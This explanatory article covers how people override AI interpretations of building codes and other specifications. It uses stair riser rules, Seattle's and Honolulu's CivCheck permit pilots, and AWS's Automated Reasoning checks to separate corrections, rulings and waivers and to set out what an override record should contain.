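# Human override of AI interpretations of technical specifications

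## What it means to override an AI's reading of a specification

A technical specification is a text that states the requirements a product, design, process or system must meet. Examples include building codes, engineering standards, software requirements and the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Someone has to work out what a specification requires in a particular case. People did this for most of the history of specifications, but AI systems now do part of it, such as comparing house plans with a building code or extracting testable rules from a standard.

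An interpretation, or reading, is a statement of what a specification requires in a particular case. An override is an authorised person's decision that replaces the AI's reading or the result that follows from it. People override readings for different reasons, and some of the readings they override are correct, so an override alone is a poor guide to what should change in the system afterwards.

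### From the text to a finding

Stairs make a convenient example because the rule is short. The International Residential Code (IRC) is a model building code for houses, published by the International Code Council (ICC), a US body. It limits a stair riser, the vertical step from one tread to the next, to 7¾ inches. Under the wording that the City of Boise (2022) reproduces, an inspector measures vertically between the front edges of neighbouring treads and ignores any carpet. The tallest riser in a flight may exceed the shortest by at most ⅜ inch.

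That limit is still current. The 2024 edition renumbers the stair provisions, but the Washington State Building Code Council's *IRC TAG Significant Changes Review* (2025) lists no change to the general riser limit. The next IRC is due in February 2027, according to *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) from the National Association of Home Builders, a trade group.

Even a rule this plain needs interpreting, because it covers stairs in general and a plan reviewer has to apply it to one stair on a drawing. The reviewer cannot tell from the wording whether the rule applies in this town, or where to measure a bottom step that meets a sloping driveway.

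An AI checker has to find the rule, extract the facts and apply the rule to them. A language model may do all three in a single answer, but a mistake still occurs at one of these steps.

Finding the rule that applies can be hard because a model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and many amend it when they do. The Oklahoma Uniform Building Code Commission adopted the first printing of the 2024 IRC, effective September 14, 2026, but not the ICC's later corrections. North Carolina limits riser height to 8¼ inches, according to the NC Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Stair risers abutting cross-sloped paved surfaces* (2023). One city set its own limit at 8 inches in an ordinance headed *IRC - Amendment of Section R311.7.5.1*. A checker that retrieves the right section from the wrong jurisdiction's code can therefore give the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

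The checker gets the facts from the drawings. Suppose the town uses the 7¾ inch limit unchanged, and the AI extracts a stair that climbs 104 inches in 13 risers. Each riser is then 104 ÷ 13 = 8 inches high, which exceeds the limit, so the AI flags the stair.

The reviewer, the qualified person who checks the AI's reading in a particular case, may see only the flag. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system's output often rests on a series of intermediate steps. To check a flag such as "Riser too high", the reviewer needs the code edition, the section, the two numbers being compared and their place on the drawing.

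### Four reasons to overturn the flag

Perhaps the AI misread the drawing. A flight normally has one more riser than it has treads, since the upper floor serves as the last tread. If the label gave 13 treads and the AI took them for risers, the stair has 14 risers of about 7.43 inches and complies. The reviewer's override is then a correction, meaning an override made because the AI was wrong about the facts or the rule. Here the AI was wrong about the facts, so the fix belongs in the extraction step and the 7¾-inch rule can stay as it is. Whoever makes the fix should also look for the opposite miscount, because a checker that counts 14 risers where there are 13 will pass an 8-inch riser without flagging it for review.

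A correction can also concern the rule. The South Carolina Code of Regulations' *IRC R311.7.5.1 Risers* limits risers to the usual 7¾ inches but allows 8 for masonry stairs. If the stair were a brick one in South Carolina, the AI's measurement would be right but its finding of a violation would be wrong, because it missed the exception. The correction should add the 8-inch limit to the system's rule for masonry stairs only, since raising the limit for all stairs would also pass wooden ones with risers that are too high.

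Some exceptions carry more than one condition. In the 2024 IRC text that the Washington State Building Code Council reviewed, a stair serving a sleeping loft may have risers of 7 to 12 inches, but tread depth and riser height then depend on each other:

tread depth = 20 inches − (4/3 × riser height)

With an 8-inch riser, the tread comes to 9⅓ inches. A checker that handles lofts therefore has to read another measurement from the drawing. It also has to establish that the space is a sleeping loft, which means, among other things, that its floor area is under 70 square feet. After any such repair, the maintainers should run a regression test, which repeats cases already decided correctly to see whether the change has broken any of them.

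Sometimes the reviewer and the AI agree about the drawing and the wording, but the wording doesn't decide the case. For example, an outdoor stair might end on paving that slopes sideways. The bottom riser has no lower tread to measure from, and its height might be 7¼ inches at one edge and 8 at the other. Someone with authority has to make a ruling, which is a choice between readings that the text leaves open. If the official decides to measure at the middle of the stair, the height is 7⅝ inches and the AI's flag is dismissed, but measuring at the tallest point upholds it.

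In August 2023, the NC Office of the State Fire Marshal answered a closely related question by allowing a sideways slope at the bottom riser, provided that riser is no taller than the others in the flight. Under that approach, an 8-inch edge below a flight of 7¾-inch risers would presumably still fail. Either way, the AI lacked the ruling and had made no mistake that anyone could repair. The remedy is to record the ruling where the system will consult it, along with the code edition it interprets. If the question keeps coming up, the better remedy is a clearer text, which only the specification owner (the body that can change the text or say officially what it means) can supply.

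The last reason for an override is a waiver, which is permission not to meet a requirement that the AI read correctly. It is the reason most easily mistaken for an error. For example, the owner of an old house wants a new stair to the attic, but a chimney leaves room for only 13 risers. The house doesn't have enough floor for the extra tread that a fourteenth would need. The AI reads the drawing correctly, finds the right rule and flags a real violation, but the official allows the stair anyway.

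Building law usually calls such a waiver a modification. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Modifications* provision, the owner must apply, and the official may grant a modification only for an individual case. The official must first find that a special reason makes strict compliance impractical, that the result keeps to the code's purpose, and that it does not weaken safety, health, accessibility or structural requirements. That last finding is hard to make for a stair steeper than the code allows. Once the official has made it, the software should log the waiver and leave the rule unchanged, so that the AI flags the next such stair too.

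An old house does not always need a waiver. The 2024 IRC exempts alterations to an existing stair where the existing space and construction leave no way to make it less steep. If the owner had been rebuilding the old attic stair, the AI would have missed this exception, and the override would have been a correction. The house and the 8-inch measurement are the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to record whether the override was a waiver or a correction.

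The difference between a ruling and a waiver also matters legally. The same edition lets a building official interpret the code but bars interpretations that have the effect of waiving a specific requirement. An official who wants to allow the attic stair must therefore grant a modification rather than rule that 7¾ means 8.

### What happens if all four go back as errors

Suppose the software has a single feedback button, and each of these cases reaches the developers in the same form: riser 8 inches, flag raised, human removed the flag. The simplest rule that fits all of them is that 8-inch risers comply. Whether the developers retrain the model on the cases, add them to its instructions as examples or adjust the threshold until the complaints stop, the software will pass the next ordinary wooden stair with 8-inch risers, even in a new house with plenty of room.

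None of the cases supports that rule. In one, the riser was never 8 inches. In another, 8 inches was lawful because the stair was masonry. The driveway stair case depended on where to measure. The attic stair did break the riser limit, but it was given permission.

More data seems likely to help a model learn exceptions, because they follow from facts about the building. A model that sees hundreds of overrides, along with the building material and the use of each stair, might well learn the masonry exception by itself. More data helps less with misread drawings, because the stored information is wrong, and a hundred more cases with the same miscount make the false pattern look stronger. It does not help with waivers, which depend on an application and an official's finding about one property. A model that learned to predict such findings would be granting permissions that nobody with authority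 had considered.

### Three powers

Deciding one case, changing the system's rule for all later cases, and changing the specification are three separate powers. A person who may overturn a flag does not automatically have the right to change how the checker treats everyone else's stairs.

The building official, or a reviewer acting for the official, decides the case. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of some systems, but a legal power may not be usable in practice. The EDPS describes a profiling system that Poland's employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

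Changing the system's rule affects applicants who had no part in the case that prompted the change, so it needs a different check. Someone must check whether the new rule matches the specification in all cases, and a regression test can do part of this. It also helps if the component that applies the rules cannot rewrite them. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes an architecture like this, which strictly separates the AI agent that develops the rules from the one that applies them and fixes human authority at set stages of the process. The proposal concerns qualitative content analysis, the sorting of texts under a codebook, so applying it to building codes is an extrapolation, though the problem looks much the same.

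Only the specification owner can change the limit itself, and changing a model code is slow. NAHB's *Make Your Voice Heard on Building Codes at Upcoming Hearings* (2025) describes the association's proposal to bring back an 8¼ inch riser nationally, a figure from an older code that many states still enforce. Such proposals were due by January 10, 2025. The International Code Council's *2025 Report of the Committee Action Hearing (CAH1)* (2025) lists the next steps as committee hearings in April and October 2025, a public comment hearing in April 2026 and an online vote of government members. The council's *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026) reports more than 2,300 code changes in the cycle and an appeals deadline of August 13, 2026. The printed IRC comes out about 25 months after the proposal deadline, and states and cities must still adopt it. NAHB does not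 mention the riser among its significant wins in the final round.

A city can change the rule faster within its own borders, as the ordinance with the 8-inch limit shows. The ICC and the city share ownership of the rule there, because the ICC writes the model text and the city decides what is binding locally. If a software engineer in a town without such an ordinance sets the checker's limit to 8 inches to stop the complaints, the engineer has in practice changed the law for every applicant whose plans nobody checks by hand.

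### What an override record should contain

An override record is the stored account of an override. Building departments already keep similar records for waivers. The Snohomish County Code's *Modifications* (2014) section requires officials to record the details in the department's files, and the Palmer Municipal Code's *Modifications* (2017) section adds a written application and a signed copy for the applicant. The 2024 IRC also requires officials to keep written decisions on requests they reject. The North Carolina document is a good model for recording rulings because it gives the code edition, section, date, question and answer.

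An AI checker adds a few fields, because someone must be able to trace the mistake, if there was one, to the step that produced it. For the miscounted stair a usable record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and evidence | Permit number; drawing sheet and revision |
| Specification | Jurisdiction, code edition, section, local amendments |
| AI's reading | Limit 7¾ inches; 104 inches ÷ 13 risers = 8 inches; violation |
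| System version | Version of the model and of its rule set |
| Human decision | No violation |
| Kind of override | Correction of fact (other options: correction of rule, ruling, waiver) |
| Reason | Label gives 13 treads; the stair has 14 risers of 7.43 inches |
| Person and authority | Name, role, source of the power to decide |
| Date | Date of the decision |
| Scope | This case only |
| Follow-up | Repair to tread and riser counting; who approved it; regression test result |

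The kind of override and the reason for it need separate fields so that each can be checked against the other. The International Code Council publishes an action, a reason and a vote for the proposals its committees decide. For proposal ADM3-25 Part I, the report lists the action as "Disapproved" but then gives the committee's reason for approving it, which is probably a clerical error. A program that learns from the action column alone will miss the contradiction that a person would notice by reading the whole entry.

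Override records also leave out every case that nobody questioned. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads reviewers to let wrong flags stand and seldom look for violations that the checker missed. For work that is not urgent, the EDPS suggests that organisations may ask people for their own decision before showing them the system's. A reviewer who has already written down 14 risers of 7.43 inches is likely to question a flag that reports 13 risers of 8 inches.

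## Building permits in Seattle and Honolulu: plan reviewers and an AI code checker

In 2025, Seattle's plan reviewers checked house plans in the usual way and only then opened the findings of CivCheck, an AI program the city was testing. CivCheck compares a permit application with local requirements so that the applicant can fix mistakes before city staff see them. Seattle has not yet made it part of its permit process. Since September 1, 2026, Honolulu has required applicants for permits to build or alter a house or duplex to get through CivCheck first, except for small jobs that qualify for a quick permit.

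Seattle published enough figures to show how often its reviewers disagreed with the software. Honolulu is the harder case because the person who disagrees there may be an applicant, who has no power to decide.

### From the drawings to a decision

According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, finished in June 2026, CivCheck uses AI to read the uploaded documents and turn their contents into structured data, then tests the data with fixed rules. The rules are deterministic, so the same data always give the same result.

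Seattle's version checked stair treads and risers, among other items. If the AI miscounted the risers of the 104-inch stair discussed earlier, the mistake would be in the data, and a reviewer who saw "13 risers" on the screen might notice it. If the limit were wrong, the mistake would be in the rule. These two mistakes are much harder to tell apart when a language model reads the plan and gives its verdict in one step.

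The reviewer then sees the finding next to the plan. In Seattle's pilot, reviewers could click "approve" if they agreed that the design met the requirement, click "needs correction" if they agreed that it did not, or send structured feedback if they thought the finding was wrong or unclear. Dheekshita Kumar, a co-founder of CivCheck, said in Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu's housing permits* (2025) that the software only suggests whether plans comply and that the reviewer always makes the final decision.

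Reviewers could agree with a CivCheck result in one click, but disagreeing took more. A reviewer with twenty more checks to go through might well skip the feedback, especially since the official decision went into another system. The pilot ran CivCheck as an isolated platform. City staff extracted applications from Accela, the city's permit software, and CivCheck's employees loaded them by hand.

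### What the software caught at intake

Seattle processes each permit application in two stages. At intake, staff check whether any documents are missing or incomplete. In plan review, several teams check whether the design complies with the land use and building codes. Both stages usually take more than one cycle of corrections and resubmission, and a cycle lasts about a month.

For the intake test, CivCheck's employees set up 34 checks and ran them on 29 residential applications that city staff had recently screened by hand. The checks looked for documents, such as a geotechnical report or a rat abatement declaration, and for details on the documents, such as signatures, scales and north arrows. CivCheck and city employees then compared the software's results with the rejection reasons staff had logged.

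Staff had logged 90 reasons, 35 of which concerned matters that the 34 checks did not cover. CivCheck found 48 of the other 55, which is 87% of those and 53% of all 90.

The city's summary gives the 87% as a share of the errors that manual reviewers found, but does not mention the 35 errors that fell outside the test. The 87% is a fair measure of how well the configured checks worked, but an applicant would care more about the 53%, because an application with only half its problems fixed is still returned to the applicant to fix the rest. The city makes much the same point in its shorter account, *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, which concludes that coverage matters as much as accuracy.

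These 29 applications were already through intake, so none of the applicants got a permit faster. The city instead calculated how long the applications would have taken if the applicants had fixed the errors beforehand. It made a similar calculation for plan review, using past projects of the same type.

| | Actual | With the pilot's checks | With wider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: median days | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
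| Intake: average cycles | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Plan review: median days | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Plan review: median cycles | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The city's headline saving of 46 days comes from the last column, which assumes that CivCheck can automate every intake check and that applicants fix everything before they submit. With the 34 checks the pilot used, the saving is 25.5 days. Plan review gains less because about six teams work in parallel, so speeding up one team shortens the review only if that team was the slowest.

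Both projections also assume that applicants fix every error the software reports. This is a reasonable way to estimate the value of correct findings, but it leaves out the time people spend disputing wrong ones. The city warns that requiring a perfect score might frustrate people with unusual designs, and four examples came up in the intake test.

### Four surveys that staff had waived

CivCheck flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey, a measured map of the ground's height and slope. The city would normally have required a survey for all four, but its screeners had not flagged them because they had used their discretion to exempt the projects.

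The City of Seattle describes a case in which staff waived a survey requirement. The site had steep slopes, which normally trigger the requirement, but the owner only wanted to do work inside an existing basement. Intake staff asked the geotechnical team, who confirmed that the work had nothing to do with the slopes, and the survey was waived.

CivCheck had apparently applied the usual requirement correctly, so by the city's description this was a waiver. The city nevertheless calls the four flags errors and suggests that further tuning would reduce them. If the vendor simply loosens the survey check, an owner who plans to dig into a steep slope might pass it without a survey.

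If the geotechnical team thinks the basement decision holds in general, a better way to tune the check would be for the city to write down that work entirely inside an existing building needs no survey. CivCheck could then determine where the work is before applying the survey rule, and the flag would be dropped for a stated reason. But one basement is weak evidence for a general exemption, and the reasons may have been different in the other three projects.

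The city also suggests letting applications proceed when they pass most but not all of their checks. This would have helped the basement owner, though it treats a missing north arrow the same as a missing survey. Applicants whom the city interviewed wanted a more precise option, which was to bypass a particular check by giving reviewers an explanation. One architect's only concern was "access to a person that can help us override in unique cases".

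Another architect worried that the software might not find evidence of compliance in projects that plainly comply. Architects include only what a reviewer needs to see in their drawings, so a rule that looks for a particular note can fail a good design because a competent architect thought the note unnecessary.

The city interviewed 20 people, most of them experienced builders and designers, and showed them a prototype in which the AI was not running. It did not show them the code compliance checks. The interviews therefore show what these people feared and wanted at intake, but not how often CivCheck would have put anyone in that position. In the intake test, 4 of 29 applications had waived surveys, which gives a rough idea.

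### Silence counted as agreement

The plan review test used 57 residential applications that were still under review. CivCheck had 67 configured checks, 20 for zoning and 47 for building requirements such as smoke alarms, ceiling heights and handrails. It performed 1,262 checks, about 22 per application. Running all 67 on every application would have meant 3,819 checks. Most of the difference probably comes from checks that did not apply, such as ramp slope for a house without a ramp.

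Reviewers gave feedback on 86 of the 1,262 checks. The City of Seattle takes the lack of feedback on the other 1,176, about 93%, to imply that reviewers agreed with CivCheck.

Silence could mean agreement, but the reviewer could also have been busy, found the interface awkward or never opened that finding. Several reviewers did complain that the interface was clunky and tended to open irrelevant documents. The city gave about 40 employees access, and at least 14 actively checked results. A count of "approve" and "needs correction" clicks would have been better evidence, because those buttons directly recorded whether reviewers agreed.

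The city also compared CivCheck's findings with the reviewers' final decisions, and they matched 91.7% of the time. In 6.4% of cases CivCheck passed something that the reviewer sent back for correction, and in 1.9% it failed something that the reviewer approved. The city calls the missed corrections "false positives" because it treats a pass as the positive result. They would be false negatives if a flag were the positive result.

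Disagreements made up 8.3% of the comparison (6.4% + 1.9%). If the comparison covered the same 1,262 checks, that is about 105 disagreements (roughly 81 missed corrections and 24 needless flags). Reviewers gave feedback on only 86 checks, so at least 19 disagreements received no feedback, and more did if any of the 86 merely asked for clarification.

The city gives no separate total for the comparison with final decisions, so that comparison may have covered fewer checks. If it covered about 1,036, 8.3% would come to 86 and the two figures would match exactly. The gap is small either way, since counting silence as agreement gives about 93% and comparing decisions gives about 92%.

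The city could verify the agreement so easily only because reviewers had already done their normal review, which gave it an independent answer to compare with CivCheck's. A department that lets reviewers start from the software's findings no longer has an independent answer. If reviewers also stop commenting on the software's mistakes, the recorded agreement will rise while the quality of the reviews falls, and the data will look the same as if the software had improved. The later section on nuclear licensing covers experiments on this tendency.

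The 6.4% is a share of all checks, including the many that any competent designer would pass, so it does not measure how well CivCheck finds violations. That would require dividing the missed corrections by all the corrections that reviewers required, a total the city does not publish. If reviewers had required 300 corrections across the 1,262 checks, for example, the 81 misses would be 27% of them, and if they had required 500, the misses would be 16%. Both rates are compatible with 92% agreement.

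If a screening tool used before the official review misses a correction, the main loss is the chance to fix the problem early, since a reviewer should still catch it later. The miss becomes a safety problem if reviewers start to rely on the tool's passing result. In a focus group, some Seattle staff warned that reviewers might look only at the items on the checklist and that applicants might assume the checklist replaces the code.

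The city decided to be cautious about compliance checks. It recommended an opt-in live pilot that would check only whether applications were complete. Based on the interviews, it advised presenting the tool as an aid, not as "an enforcement mechanism or building code interpreter".

### How the vendor adjusts the checks

The City of Seattle reports that the vendor calibrated CivCheck's checks during the test to match reviewers' interpretations more closely, and that results improved. The 92% therefore covers a changing product, and the final version may have done better. It may also have become fitted to these particular reviewers and applications. Testing it on new applications after the last adjustment would have shown whether the improvement carried over.

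Such calibration probably mixes several kinds of change. Teaching the AI to find a ceiling height on a differently labelled drawing is a simple fix. Changing a rule because reviewers consistently read a section a certain way is closer to adopting a ruling on what the code means. That might be right, since a checker that ignores local practice will frustrate its users. But agreement among reviewers does not make their reading correct, because they could all have inherited the same mistake from a predecessor.

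Honolulu went through a similar process. Clariti, which now owns CivCheck, describes the pilot there in *Honolulu, HI, Cuts Review Times by 70%*. The pilot began by identifying conflicts within the code and the department's "enforcement preferences", and the vendor then calibrated the software to local standards. Later, while plan reviewers used the software on live applications, the pilot standardised their "review logic".

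This may be one of the more valuable things CivCheck does. If one reviewer accepts a drawing and a colleague rejects it, either at least one of them is misapplying the code or there is a question nobody has answered. Setting up a rule in software forces the department to answer it. The risk is that the answer ends up in a vendor's settings, where an applicant cannot read it and the building official may not remember approving it.

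Clariti's *Guided AI Plan Review Software* explains that the company bases its rules on practice by asking what a department actually enforces, typically 200 to 250 critical checks rather than the entire code. Its example is a state drainage requirement for which one city wants an affidavit and another wants calculations on the plan. A city can reasonably decide how applicants must prove that they meet a shared rule. But if a department has quietly stopped enforcing part of the code, the software would miss that part too.

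According to Clariti, someone can change a rule in two to three minutes, though the company prefers to allow about 24 hours for testing. It also claims that every staff correction trains the system. It is unclear how, since Seattle describes the core rules as fixed. Corrections could improve the AI that reads the drawings or prompt employees to edit the rules. In the second case, the employee can at least ask the reviewer whether the override was a correction or a waiver.

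Testing a change properly also requires old cases. Lee (2026) reports in *How the AI tech required for residential permits works* that Clariti's chief executive, Cyrus Symoom, assured Hawaii Public Radio that the company does not collect and store information on submitted designs. That is good for architects who worry about their intellectual property, but a regression test requires the drawings as well as the decisions. The city would therefore have to keep a set of plans with known answers and run the checker on them whenever the vendor changes the rules. Seattle is well placed to do this because its plans are already public records and its reviewers have decided the cases.

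Clariti claims accuracy above 98%, while Seattle measured 92% by comparing the software's preliminary findings with reviewers' decisions. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Clariti attributes its figure to having an applicant or staff member, who can override the software, verify each step. This suggests that the 98% includes answers that were right only after people corrected them.

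### Honolulu's compulsory check

Honolulu requires applicants to use CivCheck for new construction, additions and alterations for single-family, two-family and duplex houses, and for accessory dwellings. According to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026), staff reject eligible applications that have not gone through CivCheck and send the applicants back to use it. Applicants who complete the process receive plans with a CivCheck watermark and an identification number, both of which they need to submit the application to the city. The department then does its own review, and passing CivCheck does not guarantee a permit.

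The department justifies the requirement by reporting that CivCheck applications averaged 7.7 corrections instead of 23.5, took 32.5 days to review instead of 73, and went through 1.4 review cycles instead of 3.4. According to a footnote in the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*, these figures are based on 19 permits that used CivCheck and 17 that did not.

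Those groups are very small, and applicants were not randomly assigned to them. CivCheck was optional at the time, so its early users may have been better organised or had simpler projects. The drop from 23.5 corrections to 7.7 is large enough that the software probably helped, but 36 permits are too few to show how much. The department's priority scheme then moved CivCheck applications to the front of the queue, so any later comparison of waiting times would mix the effect of the software with the effect of priority.

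Civil Beat (2026), a Honolulu news outlet, reported that the city does not count time spent fixing problems in CivCheck, because an application is officially created only after it leaves the program. The department advises applicants to start a few weeks before they plan to submit. If an architect spends three weeks on corrections that staff used to request, the city's processing time falls, but the client waits about as long as before. Civil Beat could not verify the department's analysis of the trial.

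In September 2026 the department's director, Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, told the city council that review cycles were down 58%, corrections 67% and review time 55%, with 40.5 days saved, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* (2026). These figures almost exactly match those from the 19 and 17 permits, so they look like the same early results. The backlog stood at 9,252, and one councilmember calculated that applications had risen 34% and permits issued only 5%.

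The backlog is weak evidence against CivCheck, though. It included commercial projects, which CivCheck did not yet cover, and more than 2,000 applications that had sat idle for over a year. The mandate was also only a few weeks old.

### What an applicant can do about a wrong finding

Suppose a Honolulu architect submits a stair with 14 risers and CivCheck counts 13. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *Getting Started With CivCheck* tells applicants to revise files with errors and have the software scan them again. Applicants can add comments for the city's plan reviewers where necessary. Once the application meets all of CivCheck's requirements, they submit it in CivCheck and then file it with the city.

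If the software miscounts the risers on a stair, the architect may be able to fix the problem by labeling them more clearly and scanning the plan again, which takes perhaps an hour and slightly improves the drawing. If the software still counts 13, the architect can add a comment, but the reviewer who could act on it sees the application only after it gets through the software check. The department's instructions do not explain whether a comment lets an application through with a failed check.

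Clariti describes a more generous arrangement, in which an applicant or staff member can override every step the AI takes and the software asks the user for information when it is not confident of a result. If Honolulu has enabled this override for applicants, the architect could correct the count and continue. But the city's instructions to meet all requirements suggest that applicants cannot override a check, at least when the result is a clear fail.

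The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *Frequently Asked Questions* also gives an email address for questions. None of the department's public guidance on CivCheck describes how to appeal a finding, names a person who can overrule one or sets a time limit for an answer. The department had 76 of its 365 positions vacant when Civil Beat reported on it, so applicants can't count on a quick answer.

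Overriding the software is most awkward when it has applied the rule correctly. An owner who needs permission for a steep attic stair has to persuade the building official, but the official's staff receive the application only after it passes the software's check, and the stair fails that check. A comment may solve this in practice. If it does not, the owner needs the department to decide on the stair before it will accept the application.

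Some applicants will change the design instead of disputing the result. Suppose CivCheck wrongly rejects a bathroom layout, and moving a wall costs less than waiting for a reply. The architect moves the wall, CivCheck passes the plan and a reviewer sees a compliant bathroom. Nobody has recorded a disagreement, so CivCheck will wrongly reject the next such bathroom too. Seattle's silent reviewers at least left final decisions to compare, but here the final decision agrees with CivCheck. To find the error, the department would have to collect the failed scans or ask applicants which changes they thought unnecessary.

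The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting requires applicants to use CivCheck only for the first submission. People at the department then review the application, and later corrections go through its ordinary review software, so applicants do not have to satisfy CivCheck again each time a reviewer asks for a change.

CivCheck may still influence what reviewers look at in a plan. Apuna explained in StateScoop's *Honolulu planning office uses ‘TurboTax-like’ AI tool to help applicants reduce mistakes* that it highlights the parts of a plan that matter and gives new staff a consistent way to go through it. This is sensible training for a new reviewer, but someone who has only learned to check what the software highlights is poorly prepared to notice what it leaves out. Clariti says a residential plan review takes 20 to 30 minutes, down from 60 to 90. It would be useful to know whether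 reviewers saved that time by spending less of it searching code books or by checking fewer things.

Denver has bought a CivCheck-based tool for $4.6 million, according to CBS Colorado's *Denver may have solved its permitting application issues by integrating AI technology*. Symoom told the station that only 30% of the city's permits cleared their first round of review. He said applicants respond to the tool's feedback by either fixing the application or marking it up. Applicants could mark up a plan when the design is fine but the software failed to find the proof.

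Los Angeles chose a different product, Archistar, after the wildfires of January 2025. It also scans designs against zoning and building codes before formal review, according to Construction Owners' *Cities Turn to AI to Speed Up Permit Reviews*. Archistar shows disagreements more explicitly, with separate results for each check from the AI, the applicant and the authority, according to its general user guide, *Review results*.

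If a city has enabled self-assessment, an applicant who thinks the AI is wrong can mark the check as compliant and add a comment. The AI's result does not change, and city reviewers see both. For the miscounted stair, the file would show a failure from the AI, a pass from the architect with a note about the 14 risers, and eventually the city's decision. This would be most of an override record, lacking only the kind of override and the version of the rules. Each city chooses whether to enable the feature, so the guide does not show whether applicants in Los Angeles can use it.

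### The building official and the appeals board

The law gives the building official much wider powers than one would guess from CivCheck's buttons. Seattle and Honolulu both adapt the International Code Council's model codes, so the International Residential Code is a good guide to how these powers relate to each other, even though each city amends it.

Besides interpreting the code and granting modifications, the official can approve an applicant's proposal to use a material, design or method that the code does not mention. The official must first find that the alternative meets the code's intent and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in respects such as strength, fire resistance, durability and safety.

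Alternatives are a particular problem for a checker built on fixed rules. Suppose an architect proposes a new type of fire-resistant wall and attaches test results. CivCheck can look for the wall rating its rule requires and report that the drawing lacks it. To approve the wall, someone has to read the test results and judge whether they prove equivalent protection. The failed check is correct, but it should send the proposal to a human reviewer rather than prompt a redesign.

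Plan reviewers usually exercise these powers on the official's behalf, and a department can decide how much to delegate. In Seattle's basement case, intake staff consulted the geotechnical team before waiving the survey. A reviewer probably needs similar advice before accepting a novel wall, but hardly needs it to disagree with CivCheck about a measurement. The software could send different kinds of override to different people, but the three responses in Seattle's pilot did not distinguish between them.

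An applicant who thinks the official is wrong can go to a board of appeals. Under the model code, its members must be qualified by experience and training and must not work for the jurisdiction. The applicant can argue that the official misinterpreted the code's true intent, that the provision does not fully apply, or that the proposed construction is equally good or better. The board can reverse the decision on those grounds, and the official must then follow its ruling. But the board cannot waive a code requirement, so an owner who admits that the attic stair is too steep and only asks for an exception will not get one from the board.

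Honolulu and Seattle differ on who makes the final decision in a dispute. Honolulu has a Building Board of Appeals that hears challenges to the department's decisions. In Seattle, a panel of the Construction Codes Advisory Board can review a decision about the code, but its conclusion is advisory and the building official makes the final decision.

All of these routes start with a decision by the official. A failed CivCheck scan is probably not one, since Honolulu describes the program as a screening tool that does not replace official review. The model code also requires the official to give written reasons for a rejection, and an applicant still trying to pass CivCheck has not yet submitted an application to reject. An applicant who filed without the watermark would at least get a rejection from the department, but the stated reason would be that they had skipped CivCheck. A board that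 hears building code disputes might then decline to consider whether the software had counted the risers correctly.

Honolulu could close this gap without weakening the mandate. An applicant who disputes a finding could submit the application with that check still marked as failed and give a reason for the dispute. A reviewer would rule on the dispute in writing, and if the reviewer upheld the finding, the applicant could appeal that decision.

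## Amazon's rule-extraction tool: experts correct the logic drawn from a document

Seattle's reviewers could object to a CivCheck finding, but the vendor controlled the rule behind it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that lets the customer's own experts see and change the rules. The tool turns a document into logical formulas and uses them to test an AI system's statements about the document's subject. It is part of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, and came out of preview in August 2025.

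### From a sentence to a formula

The expert first uploads a document, which can be up to about 100 pages long according to AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The tool splits the text into passages, and a language model picks out the statements it can express in logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), the AWS paper on the tool, calls the result a policy model. A policy model consists mainly of variables, which stand for facts such as a distance, and rules that connect the variables.

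Take an invented clause from a specification for vehicle charging sites: "a charging point within 3 m of a doorway needs a bollard unless it is wall-mounted". (A bollard is a short post that stops vehicles.) Suppose the model creates two variables, `doorwayDistanceM` for the distance in metres and `needsBollard` for whether the specification requires a bollard, and then writes this rule:

`(=> (<= doorwayDistanceM 3) needsBollard)`

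The notation puts the operator first, so `(=> x y)` means "if x, then y". The model left out the exception, so the rule requires a bollard at every charging point within 3 m of a doorway.

AWS warns about this kind of mistake in *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*. It suggests that customers with long or rambling documents first have a language model rewrite them as if-then rules, but cautions that the model can invent rules, misread conditions or drop exceptions.

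The expert can catch the mistake by comparing the rule with its source. Since February 2026 the tool has linked rules and variables to the original document, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) explains. Experts who don't read formulas can view the rules in structured English, which the tool produces from fixed templates so that no language model can add to the wording. "If the distance is at most 3, then a bollard is needed" is obviously missing something when the original sentence is next to it, but the omission would be easier to overlook late in a long review.

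This comparison is hard to automate. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into ordinary language, formalise that text again and use a formal tool to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, one of the translations went wrong, and the system tries to repair that step. But a faithful translation of the faulty bollard rule would give a sentence without an exception, and that sentence would lead back to the same formula, so the check would not detect the missing exception.

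### The failing test

The expert can also test the policy with a statement and the result they expect. The main results are VALID (the rules prove the statement), INVALID (the rules disprove it) and SATISFIABLE (the statement could be true or false, depending on something it leaves out).

For the bollard rule, the expert might write: "A wall-mounted charging point is 2 m from a doorway. It does not need a bollard." The expert expects VALID, but the tool returns INVALID.

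The tool first has three language models separately translate the statement into the policy's variables. By default, the three translations must match before the check goes ahead. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then compares the translation with the rules. In this case the solver worked correctly, because the bollard requirement does follow from the faulty rule.

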